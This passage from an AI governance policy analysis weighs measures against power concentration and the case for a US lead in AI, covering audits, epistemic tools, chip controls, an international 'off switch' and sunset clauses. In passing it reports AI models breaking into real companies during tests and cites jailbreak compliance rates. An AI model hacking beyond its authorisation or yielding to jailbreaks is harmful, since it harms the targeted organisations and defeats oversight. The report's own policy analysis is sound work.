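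A later reviewer of the post objects that advocates can't avoid much of this, because AI safety will divide Americans along party lines as soon as it becomes a major political issue, unless the country changes how it votes. If so, every safety measure will face backlash at home, and avoiding it is less of a reason to prefer neutral ones. But the objection covers only the United States. American voting had little to do with China's decision to keep out American chips and buy from its own suppliers.

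### Measures that only move the danger

A measure can also reduce one actor's chance of seizing power while increasing another's. Hadshar gave two examples in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but it may help officials abuse their position. Audits for hidden loyalties also restrain companies, but they could weaken companies as a check on the government. For example, a well-meaning company might plan to hide a switch in its military AI, for use if a president turned the systems against the public, but an audit would find it.

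The formula's list of possible leaders has to include governments as well as companies. If an audit lowers the chance of a company coup by 3 points and raises the chance of a government coup by 2, the net gain is 1 point. Whether we should make that trade depends on which of the two we trust more, and Hadshar says there is no robust answer. Some people would rather be ruled by the American government because it represents voters and faces stronger checks, while others would pick Google because they think it is more competent.

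Her example is a weak argument against audits. Nobody outside the company could tell a benevolent hidden switch from a malicious one, and a later chief executive could use a benevolent switch for another purpose. A publicly declared limit, such as training military AI to refuse illegal orders, would restrain a president without requiring anyone to trust the company's secrets.

Since nobody knows which route to concentrated power is most likely, Hadshar prefers measures that help against several of them. Her first choice is what she calls epistemic interventions, which help people understand what is happening. They include AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and more openness about what AI companies and governments do. She would also make sure courts, legislators and investigative journalists have AI as good as the president's.

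*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note on the same idea, adds that many safety measures depend on governments or the leading companies, so they could all fail together if those become hostile. Suppose two bills each have a 50% chance of failing. If both depend on the same committee chair, the chance that both fail may also be 50%. If the second measure is instead a fact-checking tool that anyone can build, with an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25%.

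The note also partly answers the worry about adoption. A safety method is useless under a leader who ignores it, but a tool for analysing public records can help even if only a few journalists use it. The note deliberately makes the optimistic case, and it gives no evidence yet that such tools would restrain a powerful leader. Hadshar points out that a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help plotters.

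### The case for backing a leader now

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues the opposite. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and says the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they act soon. They would do this by tightening chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, and speeding up the use of AI in democracies.

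The paper argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that the United States could negotiate better with China on safety from a position of strength. In this report's terms, the longer lead would have both a safety effect and a selection effect, and waiting would lose both.

To show that American and Chinese developers differ, Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. These large differences make p higher for American companies as a group, at least on misuse. They are much weaker evidence about which country's developers would keep control of a far more capable system, given that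 American models broke into several real companies during tests in 2026.

Anthropic is also an interested party. Tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and limits on copying would protect its own models.

More basically, the paper gives little reason to think the leader would spend the extra months on caution. It expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. That is close to Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader with a wider lead has more to lose by slowing down. Politics may also work against caution. Forethought warns that a government that merges its AI projects to beat China may find it harder to slow down later, even with a bigger lead. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). A longer American lead would do little for safety while he held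 that view.

The existing lead may also be long enough. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage is mainly that it has nine times China's computing power for AI, somewhat more than Epoch's figures suggest. As AI systems take over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so a few months of caution now would be easier to make up. Parrack admits that this could fail if export controls break down or if China pools its chips and the United States doesn't.

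ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. It compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader, because they learn from American models, copy methods that already work and pick up leaked ideas. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change.

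The cycling comparison works best for delayed releases. If American companies also slowed their research, they would lose some ground, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would lose the lead. Both analyses assume that the United States keeps its present chip advantage, so they support maintaining some controls. But they weaken the case for a much longer lead, because the current one already allows more caution than the United States has shown.

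### Preparing to decide later

Countries can prepare to halt dangerous AI development while the leader is still unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that they build an "off switch" in advance, which would give them the technical, legal and institutional means to halt it if they ever choose to. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default, and they want countries to use the switch. A government that disagrees could still want to have the switch in case its own view is wrong.

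Their ratings of four possible futures show what they fear from entrenchment.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then an international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project that seeks dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
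| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project, the most entrenching of the four, does well only on misuse, because one guarded project is less likely to let dangerous models spread. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they assess the halt as if it had already been achieved. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. A donor would have to multiply its benefits by the chance of achieving it, which may be small.

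Preparation is still useful even if that chance is small. For example, a register of large chip clusters would help enforce a halt, but it would also help inspectors check a much more modest agreement. Several states would still have to share control of the switch itself.

### Entrenching measures that bet less on one leader

Governments can often keep much of an entrenching measure's benefit while reducing the harm if they have picked the wrong leader.

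They can make the help conditional. Suppose a government offers cheap computing power to X only if X passes an outside audit. The audit catches a careless X two times in three, so the expected harm falls from 3 points to 1. It also wrongly fails a careful X one time in five, so the benefit falls from 5 points to 4. The threshold drops from 57% to 50%, even though the audit makes many mistakes. If the government offers the same help to any company that passes, it doesn't need to pick X.

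Conditions can work between states too. The United States could offer to relax some chip controls and open its largest data centres to inspectors if China opened its own. The controls would then give China a reason to accept verification.

How well a condition works depends on who judges whether it has been met. If a president can decide which company is "safe", companies will try to please the president, and the measure will have moved power from companies to the government in the way Hadshar describes. As with licensing, published criteria and independent assessors would reduce this danger.

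Legislators could also set a subsidy, an antitrust exemption or a chip rule to expire after a year or two unless they renewed it. The companies that benefit would then have to argue for it again, with newer evidence about who leads and how the leading companies behave. Even a year is long for measures that favour particular companies, since the lead has often changed hands several times within a year. Rules about countries can run for longer because the United States has stayed ahead throughout.

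Letting a measure expire works well only if the advantage it gave then fades. A company that has used two years of subsidised chips to automate its research may keep its advantage without them. The people who gain from a rule will also lobby to renew it, and they will probably be richer by then. So a measure should end before a lead might become permanent, but this is hard to arrange because nobody knows when that could first happen.

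Governments can also apply a measure to every developer above a set capability. Domestically, they could require the leading companies to meet a common standard for securing model weights. Qureshi's summary of the Hadshar interview describes an international version modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. An international body would set the terms and hire several competing developers, so none would have the only frontier project. Hadshar prefers this to a single institution that does all the work itself.

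Some rules can apply to whichever developer is in front. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best one. If the computing power from chips keeps doubling every six months and algorithmic efficiency every eight, effective computing power grows tenfold in about 11 months. A competitor that bought the weights would therefore never be much more than 11 months behind.

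Today this rule would change little between the leading American companies, because they are already much closer than that. It would matter if one of them began to pull away by automating its research. The rule conflicts with weight security, since every sale creates another copy to guard, so buyers should have to meet the seller's security standard. A model with dangerous hacking or biological skills might be too risky to sell even to buyers who meet that standard, and the leader could offer supervised access instead.
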